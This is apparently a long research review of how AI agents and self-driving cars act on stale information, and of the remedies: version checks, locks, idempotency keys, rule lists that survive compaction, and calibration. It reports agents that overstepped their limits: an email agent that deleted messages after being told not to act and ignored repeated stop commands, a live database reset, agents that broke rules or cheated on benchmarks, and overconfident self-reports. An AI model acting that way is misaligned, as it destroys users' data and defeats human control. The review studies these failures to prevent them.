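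With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the drop in vulnerable runs amounts to about three tasks. The shorter gap is more useful, because for the file that changes every 20 minutes, it would cut expected errors per 10,000 actions from 15 to less than one. But this kind of fused tool still makes two separate calls, so another program can change the data between them.

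### A race between two agents

A race occurs when the result depends on the order in which two programs happen to act. Lyu and colleagues recorded one on Kubernetes, a system for running many services on a group of computers. A faulty update had left three services running a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair them, while Agent B had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one of these services that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

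| Time | What happens | What agent A takes to be true | What agent B takes to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the running services | Three services need repair | Nothing yet |
| 4.5 s | B looks up the service's version | Three services need repair | This is the version to copy |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary from the bad version | Three services need repair, but there are now four | The canary matches the service |
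| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | The repair is complete | The canary matches the service, but it no longer does |

Both agents reported success but left the canary on the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up on the right version. A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it outside its task.

Checking A's list of services again at 8.2 seconds would have caught this error, since the list had been out of date for about two seconds by then. Another reading by B would not have helped, because the service was still on the bad version when B created the canary. Dividing the work would not have helped either, because the two agents never changed the same thing.

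### Making the write depend on the check

A version check stops an agent from overwriting a single record that has changed since the agent last read it. The database stores a version number with the record and raises it at every change. When the agent writes, it sends the number it last read. The database compares the two numbers and makes the change in one indivisible step, so the record can't change between the check and the write. If the agent read version 17 and the record is now at version 18, the write fails.

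The drawback is that any change blocks the write, even an irrelevant one such as a new note for auditors. A condition check is more selective because it tests only the facts that make the action safe, for example "publish this data only if it has still passed validation". The table shows what happened when Zheng and colleagues forced changes into the gap.

| Protection | Trials with an unsafe write | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Trials completed safely |
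|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Brief lock on the record | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The condition check looks clearly better than the version check, but it covers only the conditions a developer has thought of. The researchers also tried five dangers their conditions left out, such as an approval that had expired. The condition check let all five through, while the version check stopped three. The version check missed the other two because they involved changes to a different record, so the version number stayed the same.

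The storage agent faced this last difficulty because the change was in the settings file, so a version check on the disk would have passed. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent deletes a file while another program starts to rely on it. Making the delete command search for programs that relied on the file worked when the other program had already finished, but failed in all 100 trials when the two overlapped. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock first, which raised its median time from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds. In the storage agent's case, anyone editing the backup settings would have to use the same lock as the agent.

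The program that runs the agent should keep the version numbers itself. When the language models supplied them, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the program recorded them. The unsafe writes happened because a model sometimes gave the wrong number and the record had since reached exactly that number. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 44% of its proposals.

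An agent whose write is rejected also needs to know why. A further test with small open models used cases where no retry was safe. When the models learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried after 48% of rejections. The rate fell to 27% with current data, to 5% when the message also said that a safety condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. The database would have blocked these retries too, but each one wastes time.

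### Checking everything the agent has read

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the version check to everything an agent has read. In the paper's system, STORM, several coding agents work in one shared folder. An agent's write fails if any file it has read has since changed. STORM then returns the current contents of the target file and lists what has changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

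STORM was compared with a single agent and with agents in separate workspaces. The task was to rewrite the code of 16 Python libraries from scratch. The table gives the average share of tests passed per library.

| Model | Single agent | Separate workspaces | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

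STORM beat separate workspaces with every model, but it beat the single agent on this measure only with Claude. It led with all three models on the total number of tests passed, which gives large libraries more weight. STORM's agents also left comments explaining their intentions, so the version checks may not account for the whole difference. With Claude and up to four coding agents, the STORM runs cost about $290, compared with roughly $66 for the single agent.

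A broad check can also reject too much. Agents often search whole folders or list every service before they start, so many later changes affect something they have read. In the canary example, a strict check would reject work whenever anyone altered any service on the list.

### Locks that last as long as the agent thinks

A lock prevents others from changing something until its holder has finished. To protect a decision, an agent must hold the lock from its first reading to its last write. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) compared locks held for the whole workflow with locks that covered only one tool call. Four agents worked on the same customer orders, some cancelling them and others changing the address. The workflow locks allowed no conflicting changes. The shorter locks allowed three per run, the same number as with no locks, because each agent released its lock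 while it was planning.

A lock held for milliseconds barely delays other processes, but a language model may hold one for minutes while it thinks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, let its agents claim tasks through a shared file with a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Some agents also forgot to release the lock or changed the file without taking it. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin adds that more instructions in the prompt didn't help. The program that runs the agents is therefore a better place to manage locks than the model.

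Locks can also cause a deadlock, in which two agents each wait for something the other has locked. Lyu and colleagues saw 0.81 deadlocks per trial on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict. They compared locks with two other methods. One lets each agent run freely, then checks whether anything it read has changed and restarts it if so. The other, their own system CoAgent, notifies an agent as soon as something it has read changes and lets it repair only the affected part of its work.

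| Method | Time for the canary example | Canary on the right version? | Average speed over ten pairs of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 |
| Locks for the whole task | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 |
| Check at the end and restart | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 |
| Notify and repair | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Restarting used 83% more tokens than running the agents in turn, because each conflict discarded all of an agent's work. With CoAgent, agent B learned that the service had a new version, changed the canary to match, and kept everything else. CoAgent used 15% more tokens across the ten pairs.

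CoAgent depends on the model's judgement. In five of 100 trials, the agent received the notification but wrongly decided it didn't matter. The system also needs a way to undo each action so that it can reverse changes made in the wrong order. All ten pairs involved two agents and a single model, so the results provide little evidence about larger teams.

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Mohammadi and colleagues' system delays these actions until the rest of the workflow has succeeded. In 500 trials where the workflow failed or had to stop, it sent no emails, while a method that relied on undoing earlier steps sent 400. The protection depends on labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers labelled the email tool as reversible, the system sent 300 of the 500 emails.

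### Giving each agent its own copy

Coding agents can avoid interfering with each other by working on separate copies of a project's files. The version-control program Git supports this with worktrees, which are separate folders that share one project history. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) explains that conflicts then arise during merging, when ordinary tools can detect them, rather than during the work, when they can silently corrupt files.

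Git detects a conflict when two agents have edited the same lines. But if one agent changes the inputs a function takes and another writes new code that calls it the old way, the merge may succeed and leave a broken program. Tests can catch some of these errors. Until the merge, each agent works from a copy that lacks the others' changes and becomes more out of date as they work.

The measured benefits vary. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, used separate workspaces and a manager agent, and required tests before each merge. On the same 16 libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 53.1% with one agent to 59.1% with up to four, but the cost roughly quadrupled and the running time more than doubled. In the STORM comparison, separate workspaces did worse than a single agent with all three models. Liu and colleagues found that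 separate workspaces trailed STORM most on libraries whose files depended heavily on one another.

Cursor's later system gives each worker its own copy and tolerates some conflict. Lin reports that when the team required error-free code at every step, small mistakes halted the whole system, so the team let errors through and relied on other agents to fix them. Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. This approach suits a program that nobody is using yet, but not a live database or a customer's order, which an agent usually can't copy and merge back. A copy must also be fully separate, as one developer learned when a mirror turned out to contain links into the live project.

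### When an action may or may not have worked

Sometimes an agent sends a request and gets no reply. The server may never have received the request, or it may have carried it out and lost the connection before answering. Trying again is right if the request never arrived, but it may charge a customer twice if the first request went through.

Verify-before-retry means checking whether an action took effect before repeating it. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested this on two simulated office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times.

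| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicate actions, immediate retry | Runs with duplicate actions, verify before retry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer account, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, where 35% of calls timed out after the server had received the request, the share of customer tasks that ended correctly rose from 64% to 100%. In a separate test, checking without retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying, so most of the benefit came from the check.

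The check can itself return an old reading, because many services take a moment to show a change. Suppose 70% of requests that time out have in fact worked, and an immediate check overlooks one success in ten. When the check finds nothing, the probability that the action has nevertheless happened is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1} \approx 0.19$$

Nearly one retry in five would then be a duplicate. Waiting briefly before checking makes duplicates less likely. The check should also be able to return "unknown", as it can in the system tested by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues. It should look for the complete result, because an invoice may exist without its amount.

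Some requests are designed to be safe to repeat. Setting an account's status to "active" twice has the same effect as doing it once, but adding $50 to a balance twice adds $100. Repeating a request that sets a value can still do harm if someone else has changed that value since the first attempt, so the request may need a version check too.

For payments and messages, the agent can attach an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the agent repeats a request. A server that supports such keys recognises the repeat and doesn't carry it out again. Each key has to belong to one intended action. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs partly from the time, rounded to a fixed period, so a retry that falls in the next period would get a new key and the server would treat it as a new request.

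### What each method covers and costs

| Method | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading again | Changes in the last second or two | One more tool call |
| Repairing the context | Unmonitored changes and earlier conclusions | Software that monitors every source |
| Fused tools | Changes between the two calls | A new tool for each pair of steps |
| Version check | Changes to other records | Rejections after harmless changes |
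| Condition check | Dangers that nobody listed | Writing the conditions for each action |
| Lock for the whole task | Changes by people or programs that ignore the lock | Most of the time saved by working in parallel |
| Separate workspaces | Incompatible changes to different files | Merging, testing and rework |
| Notify and repair | Changes that the model wrongly dismisses | An undo procedure for each tool |
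| Verify before retry | Results that are slow to appear | One check after each unclear result |

For a single agent with a few dangerous commands, a new reading followed by a condition check probably gives the most protection for the time it takes. The reading lets the model change its plan, and the condition check catches changes in the seconds after the reading. Both take little time compared with the model's thinking.

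A version check does not protect against an error when the agent has the wrong target. The live database that Claude Opus 5 reset could have passed a version check. A condition check could have stopped the command if it had required the database to be labeled as temporary.

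## Maps, summaries and memories that events have overtaken

The checks in the previous section run just before a risky action, but much of the information a system relies on never gets such a check, because the system stored it long ago and now treats it as settled. A car may follow a map made months earlier, and a software agent may continue from a summary of its own work or from old notes about a user.

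### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems that could drive on freeways without a human. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures and response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction.

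Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It does not mention an out-of-date map. A car with the second fault might have correctly detected the cones but driven between them anyway to avoid a hazard it had wrongly given higher priority.

The new software recognises construction zones better, prioritises them more appropriately over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff help more. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The filing includes no test results for the remedy. Waymo's measures after the Phoenix events had not prevented the Bay Area events, although the Bay Area events involved closed lanes rather than closed ramps.

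Advance information cannot cover every temporary hazard. A schedule of roadworks, for example, would not list a flood. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because they could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). One empty car had driven into a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather.

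### Weighing a stored map against a live sign

A map is a good source for a ramp's position and shape, which rarely change, but a poor one for whether the ramp is open tonight. Software that assumes a ramp is open because its map lists no closure is making the closed-world assumption described earlier.

The belief update shows how much weight a live sign deserves. Suppose a ramp is closed one night in 500. The car's detector recognises a closure sign 90% of the time, and at one open ramp in a thousand it mistakes something else for such a sign. If it detects a sign, the probability that the ramp is closed is

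$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.9}{0.002 \times 0.9 + 0.998 \times 0.001} \approx 0.64$$

One detection therefore raises the probability of a closure from 0.2% to 64%. The starting figure of 0.2% already reflects the map's good record, so that record is no reason to discount the sign further.

The car should often act on much weaker evidence. If driving into a construction zone at speed is a hundred times worse than taking a needless detour, the car should avoid the ramp whenever the probability of a closure exceeds about 1%. A single cone that is ten times as likely at a closed ramp as at an open one raises the probability to 2%. Slowing down is less of an inconvenience than a detour, so the car should do it at even lower probabilities. This supports Waymo's decision to make its cars slow down for possible construction zones.

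Advance information helps most when the detector misses the sign. In the second row of the table, a road authority has listed a closure for tonight, and such listings are right nine times in ten.

| Advance information | Chance of closure before looking | After detecting a sign | After detecting no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 64% | 0.02% |
| Closure listed for tonight | 90% | 99.99% | 47% |

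A car that misses the sign becomes even more confident that the ramp is open if it doesn't have the listing. With the listing, it still estimates a 47% chance of a closure, which is ample reason to stay off the ramp. The listing can also go out of date, for instance if the crew finishes early, but a car should override it only when it has a clear view of where the sign would stand.

### The instruction that vanished from an inbox

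A language-model agent on a long task eventually fills its context window. The program running it then usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), compaction usually starts when the window is 90% to 95% full. The agent can recover information missing from the summary only if it is stored elsewhere, such as in a file.

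In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that the instruction had worked well on a "toy inbox", but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. According to Fortune (2026), she had used the test inbox for weeks. If it was too small to trigger compaction, testing there could not have revealed the problem.

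A screenshot shows Yue telling the agent three times in three minutes to stop while it kept running deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Fortune reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but at least one command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on a "keep list".

Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and it may be incomplete. She later wrote that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones.

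Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They told it to suggest emails to delete but not to act, and compacted the context into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries dropped the rule against acting, and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it.

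In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The table compares the two experiments.

| Experiment | Rule broken before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, with the rule put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox, one model | 0% | 30% | 13% |
| Nine workplace rules, seven models | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Putting the rule back worked fully in Chen's test but not in the inbox, possibly because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, so restating the rule would still have left the agent with a summary that called for deletions.

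Chen's 30% figure depends on very short summaries. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit on summary length fell from 300 words to 15. Compaction raised violations of rules specific to one organisation by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database, by 6 points. Models often follow those general norms without being told.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summary, but in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's.

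### Which conditions a summary drops

A summary mainly helps the agent continue its task, and it can do so without knowing what is forbidden, so prohibitions are easy to lose. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 requirements before the conversation was compacted into a summary. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

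The researchers also ran three recent models on a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program from scratch. Its instructions include three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Had the loss continued at the first summary's rate, hardly any rules would have survived ten rounds, but it slowed, probably in part because the models differed so much. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted 0.51 rules on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.73, although the models had explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist.

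The number of compactions barely affected the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows. Their work was on disk, so they could reread it. A developer who looked only at task scores would not notice that the models had lost the rules. But this loss did not explain the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

Wang and colleagues found that summaries lost far more, keeping only 17% of conditions on average. Their main tests used open models and placed an unrelated condition at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, which is harder than a typical coding session. Summaries kept conditions more often when they were nearer the end or in shorter texts. Marking a condition as important helped, but did not reliably preserve it.

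### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store the rules where compaction can't alter them. In Chen's test, violations rose by 33 to 50 percentage points after compaction when the rules arrived in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool output, but didn't rise when the same rules were in the system message, a block of instructions that the program preserves in full.

Users don't write their conditions in the system message, so the program has to find them. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and copy any condition it found into a separate list, which the program added after the summary. The list kept over 90% of conditions in each of three settings. With the list, the main model answered between 93% and 96% of test questions in line with the condition, up from about 54%, which was close to guessing because each question had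 two options.

A stronger protection for a dangerous action such as deletion would be a tool that runs only if an approval has been recorded. It would work even if the agent no longer had the rule in memory, much like the condition checks on database writes.

A rule can also remain in memory after it stops applying. The list in Wang and colleagues' method grows as users state conditions, but they describe no step for removing conditions that a user withdraws. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies this problem in memories that link each rule to its source. It found that models which could check only a few links often relied on an inherited rule without discovering that a newer record had withdrawn it. Adding rules for choosing which memories to check made their decisions accurate again.

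### When the user's life has changed

An agent's long-term memory is a store of facts that its program keeps between sessions and retrieves when they seem relevant. Someone may tell an assistant in spring that they cycle to work, then mention in autumn that they have broken a leg. The assistant should then stop planning bicycle commutes, even though the second message doesn't contradict the first.

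Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 such cases and placed them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the cases, the new message concerns the same fact, for example when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines another. Each case comes with three tests:

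- State resolution asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- Premise resistance builds the old fact into a request, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The assistant must reject the premise.
- Implicit policy adaptation makes an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week. The assistant must apply the new fact without a reminder.

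The table shows averages across the two kinds of case. LightMem is an existing memory system and CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own prototype. Both use GPT-4o-mini to answer.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
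| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the best of any existing system. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked about it, but usually accepted the same fact when a request was based on it. A user who has forgotten mentioning a change is likely to make the second kind of request.

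In the premise tests, LightMem's search returned the new message in 77.5% of cases, but the system still failed in 99% of those. The old message ranked first in 84.5% of searches because it was more similar to the question. For example, a question about cycling resembles an old message about cycling more than a new one about a broken leg. LightMem could have corrected its records earlier, when the new message arrived. It retrieved the old message at that point in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

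CUPMem makes that decision when it stores the new message. A language model checks each related memory and either keeps it, replaces it, marks it as stale or marks the current state as unknown. Related memories include those about other areas of the user's life that the change might affect, so a message about a broken leg prompts a review of travel habits. When the user later asks for something, the system bases its answer on active memories and treats stale ones only as history.

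CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But it scored only 37.5% on ordinary requests, well below Gemini's 63%, so it was much better at discarding an old fact than at acting on the new one. Chao and colleagues designed both CUPMem and the benchmark, although they fixed CUPMem's categories before the evaluation and didn't take them from the benchmark.

*MEME* found even weaker results on chains of dependent facts. Six memory systems averaged 2.9% at updating facts that depended on a changed one and 1.4% at recognising that an earlier answer had become uncertain. Most of the stronger language models did not close the gap.

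### Retiring a fact without deleting it

Another approach is to record when each fact was true and use a fixed rule to determine which value is current. Search alone isn't enough, according to *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), because after a programmer renames a function, the old and new names look almost equally relevant and the search returns both. The paper's system, MemStrata, records an end time for the old fact when a new value replaces it, but keeps the fact for questions about the past. Using a language model to check search results for relevance took about eight times as long and did not solve the problem, according to the paper, because the model had no information about time.

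*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) adds a ranking of sources. Users, tool results and code changes rank highest, followed by documents and then the agent's own guesses. A new value replaces the current one only if its source ranks at least as high. The table follows one fact, the database that a payment service uses.

| Day | Source | Value | What LEDGER does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Records version 14 as current |
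| 3 | Project document | PostgreSQL 12 | Sets the value aside as disputed |
| 9 | Log of a database migration | PostgreSQL 16 | Ends version 14's period and makes version 16 current |

On day 10, LEDGER answers "16" to a question about the present and "14" to a question about day 6. On new coding conversations that the team generated, a version that could also search the original messages answered 91.1% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that received the whole history. On 210 questions from a public benchmark, both scored 74.8%, but LEDGER sent the model only 1% as much text.

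A fixed ranking is cruder than the calculation for the closed ramp. If the user's statement is out of date and a newer document is right, LEDGER rejects the document, even if ten more documents agree with it. It also dates each change to the message that reports it, so a user who writes "we migrated last Tuesday" is recorded as having migrated on the day of the message. Its rule compares only values of the same fact, so learning that the user has broken a leg would not make it discard the record that they cycle to work.

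Recording dates doesn't help if the agent still receives the old values. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared dated records with a history written as ordinary prose. The dated records did slightly worse, with 72 correct answers out of 81 compared with 79 for the prose, because the system displayed retired values alongside current ones. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, argue that one step should extract the evidence and a separate step should apply the policy for resolving conflicts.

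An agent can do worse with a short memory it maintains itself than with the full conversation. *Ground Truth First* cites a test on changed facts in which the memory scored 15 percentage points lower. Accuracy with the memory fell from 68% to 28% as conversations grew 24 times longer.

### Notes that help one model and mislead another

An agent's notes can also preserve its mistakes. Toh and colleagues gave four models a lasting memory in the benchmark whose commands swap names between tasks. The memory held recipes for completed tasks and a list of what each command did, with a confidence level for each entry. Each model received both at every step and could revise them as it worked.

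| Model | Stale calls per task, without memory | With memory | Episodes completed, without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35% | 60% |

Memory roughly halved stale calls for Qwen and Gemini 3.5 Flash, made no real difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro and increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Toh and colleagues suggest that a lasting record can keep an old name in use if the model doesn't update it properly. They found that the benefit of memory depended heavily on regular pruning.

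All four models, including Claude, still completed more episodes with memory. Only a quarter of the names changed at each swap, so most of the notes remained correct, and an occasional wasted call was a smaller setback than having to rediscover every command. Each model had only 20 episodes, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's gain was a single episode.

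## Getting confidence to fall when information is missing, and asking for help

An agent that checks everything before every step gets little done, so it needs a signal for when to check again or call for help. It could use a drop in its own confidence, but most confidence scores measure only doubt about the reading the agent received and leave out the chance that something relevant was hidden or has changed since.

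The storage agent might be 99% sure that the settings file named disk A when it read the file at nine o'clock. Under the earlier assumption about edits, the file has only about a 74% chance of being unchanged by half past nine, so the agent should be about 73% sure of its plan (0.99 × 0.74). Reading the nine o'clock text more carefully can raise only the 99%, because it doesn't affect whether the file has changed since.

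Camera-based detectors have a similar gap. A typical detector gives a confidence score only to the objects it finds, so it has no score to lower for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

### A detector that is right about everything it can see

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of miscalibration. The tester sorts predictions into groups with similar stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

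$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

Suppose a car's software examines 1,000 places beside the road and reports its confidence that each is empty. It can see 800 of them. Parked vehicles block its view of the other 200, but because it detects nobody there, it reports 99% confidence that each of those is empty.

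| Places | Stated confidence | Number of places | Actually empty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In view | 99% | 600 | 594 (99%) | 0 |
| In view | 80% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0 |
| Blocked | 99% | 200 | 180 (90%) | 9 points |

The ECE is zero for the places in view. Of all 1,000 places, the software calls 800 empty with 99% confidence, and 774 of those (96.75%) are empty. The gap of 2.25 points, weighted by 0.8, gives an ECE of 0.018, which still looks excellent. But 26 of the 800 places are occupied, and 20 of those are behind parked vehicles.

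The error grows when the car has to judge a whole street. If five places are blocked from view and each is independently empty 90% of the time, the chance that nobody is hidden is 59%, but multiplying the software's five scores gives 95%.

Many test sets would not show even the small overall error, because they have labels only for objects that the sensors could detect. A tester therefore needs labels for hidden objects and a separate ECE for blocked places. The software also needs a separate estimate for those places, based on how often people are there. If it reported 90% for each blocked place, its ECE would return to zero.

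### How sure agents are of their own success

For a software agent, the most useful figure is often the chance that the whole task will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that good calibration at each step is not enough to determine that chance. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of each step in a ten-step task and is right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. If errors occur only when one false belief ruins every step, it succeeds 90% of the time. If no two errors ever occur in the same attempt, it could fail every time.

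In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured whole-task confidence on 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. One agent wrote a solution, and agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the code but not run it. Agents also gave estimates during the work, and a reviewer gave one after seeing the finished solution. A second reviewer had instructions to look for bugs before estimating.

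| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The agents' confidence estimates fell during the work, but the average estimates for solutions that later passed and for those that later failed stayed within five points of each other. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would therefore have interrupted good and bad runs about equally.

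In one task, the agent needed the exact name of a browser setting. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly listed the missing name as the biggest risk. The reviewer then saw a plausible solution and raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. The finished code had made the missing information harder to notice.

Looking for bugs reduced the ECE for all three models, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and more than doubled the cost per review. But for GPT, it lowered the estimates by about the same amount on good and bad solutions. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to match past results cut its ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the rescaled estimates were no more useful for identifying which solutions would fail. An agent that always reported 35% would be almost perfectly calibrated on these tasks, but its reports would not help anyone decide which solutions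 to check.

According to Kaddour and colleagues, Barkan, Black and Sourbut also found overconfidence in every model they tested on coding tasks in 2025. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Prompting for more detail about uncertainty also slightly lowered the average success rate across five models, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

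Lin and Lan tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task, much as the overall ECE hid the blocked places.

Doubt may also fade just when it would be most useful. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked models' beliefs as they chose moves in small worlds described in text. The models reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision. A program that asks a model for its confidence just before a risky command may therefore get a figure that is too high.

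### Taking the score from somewhere else

A program can also estimate a model's confidence from its internal activity instead of its text. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that this gives a far more reliable signal. This method could reveal doubts that the model leaves out of its answer, but an edit that never reached the model does not affect its activity, so the method cannot detect it.

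An agent trained on outcomes can, in principle, learn to allow for changes it can't see. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent write, beside each action, its estimate of the chance that the whole episode will succeed. Training rewards estimates that match the outcomes. If old readings often led to failure during training, the agent could learn to report less confidence when it relies on one. It would still need some sign of a reading's age, and its estimates would be too high if changes became more common after training.

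### Relying on whatever the environment provides

Agents often fail to check a claim even when they have access to evidence that would correct them. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, built 55 cases in which an agent comes across a plausible but false claim and has at least one way to check it. In one, an agent must choose which address to export a report to. According to an old note, the new address failed and the old one should be used, but the current registry lists the new one as correct. The agent fails if it chooses the old address.

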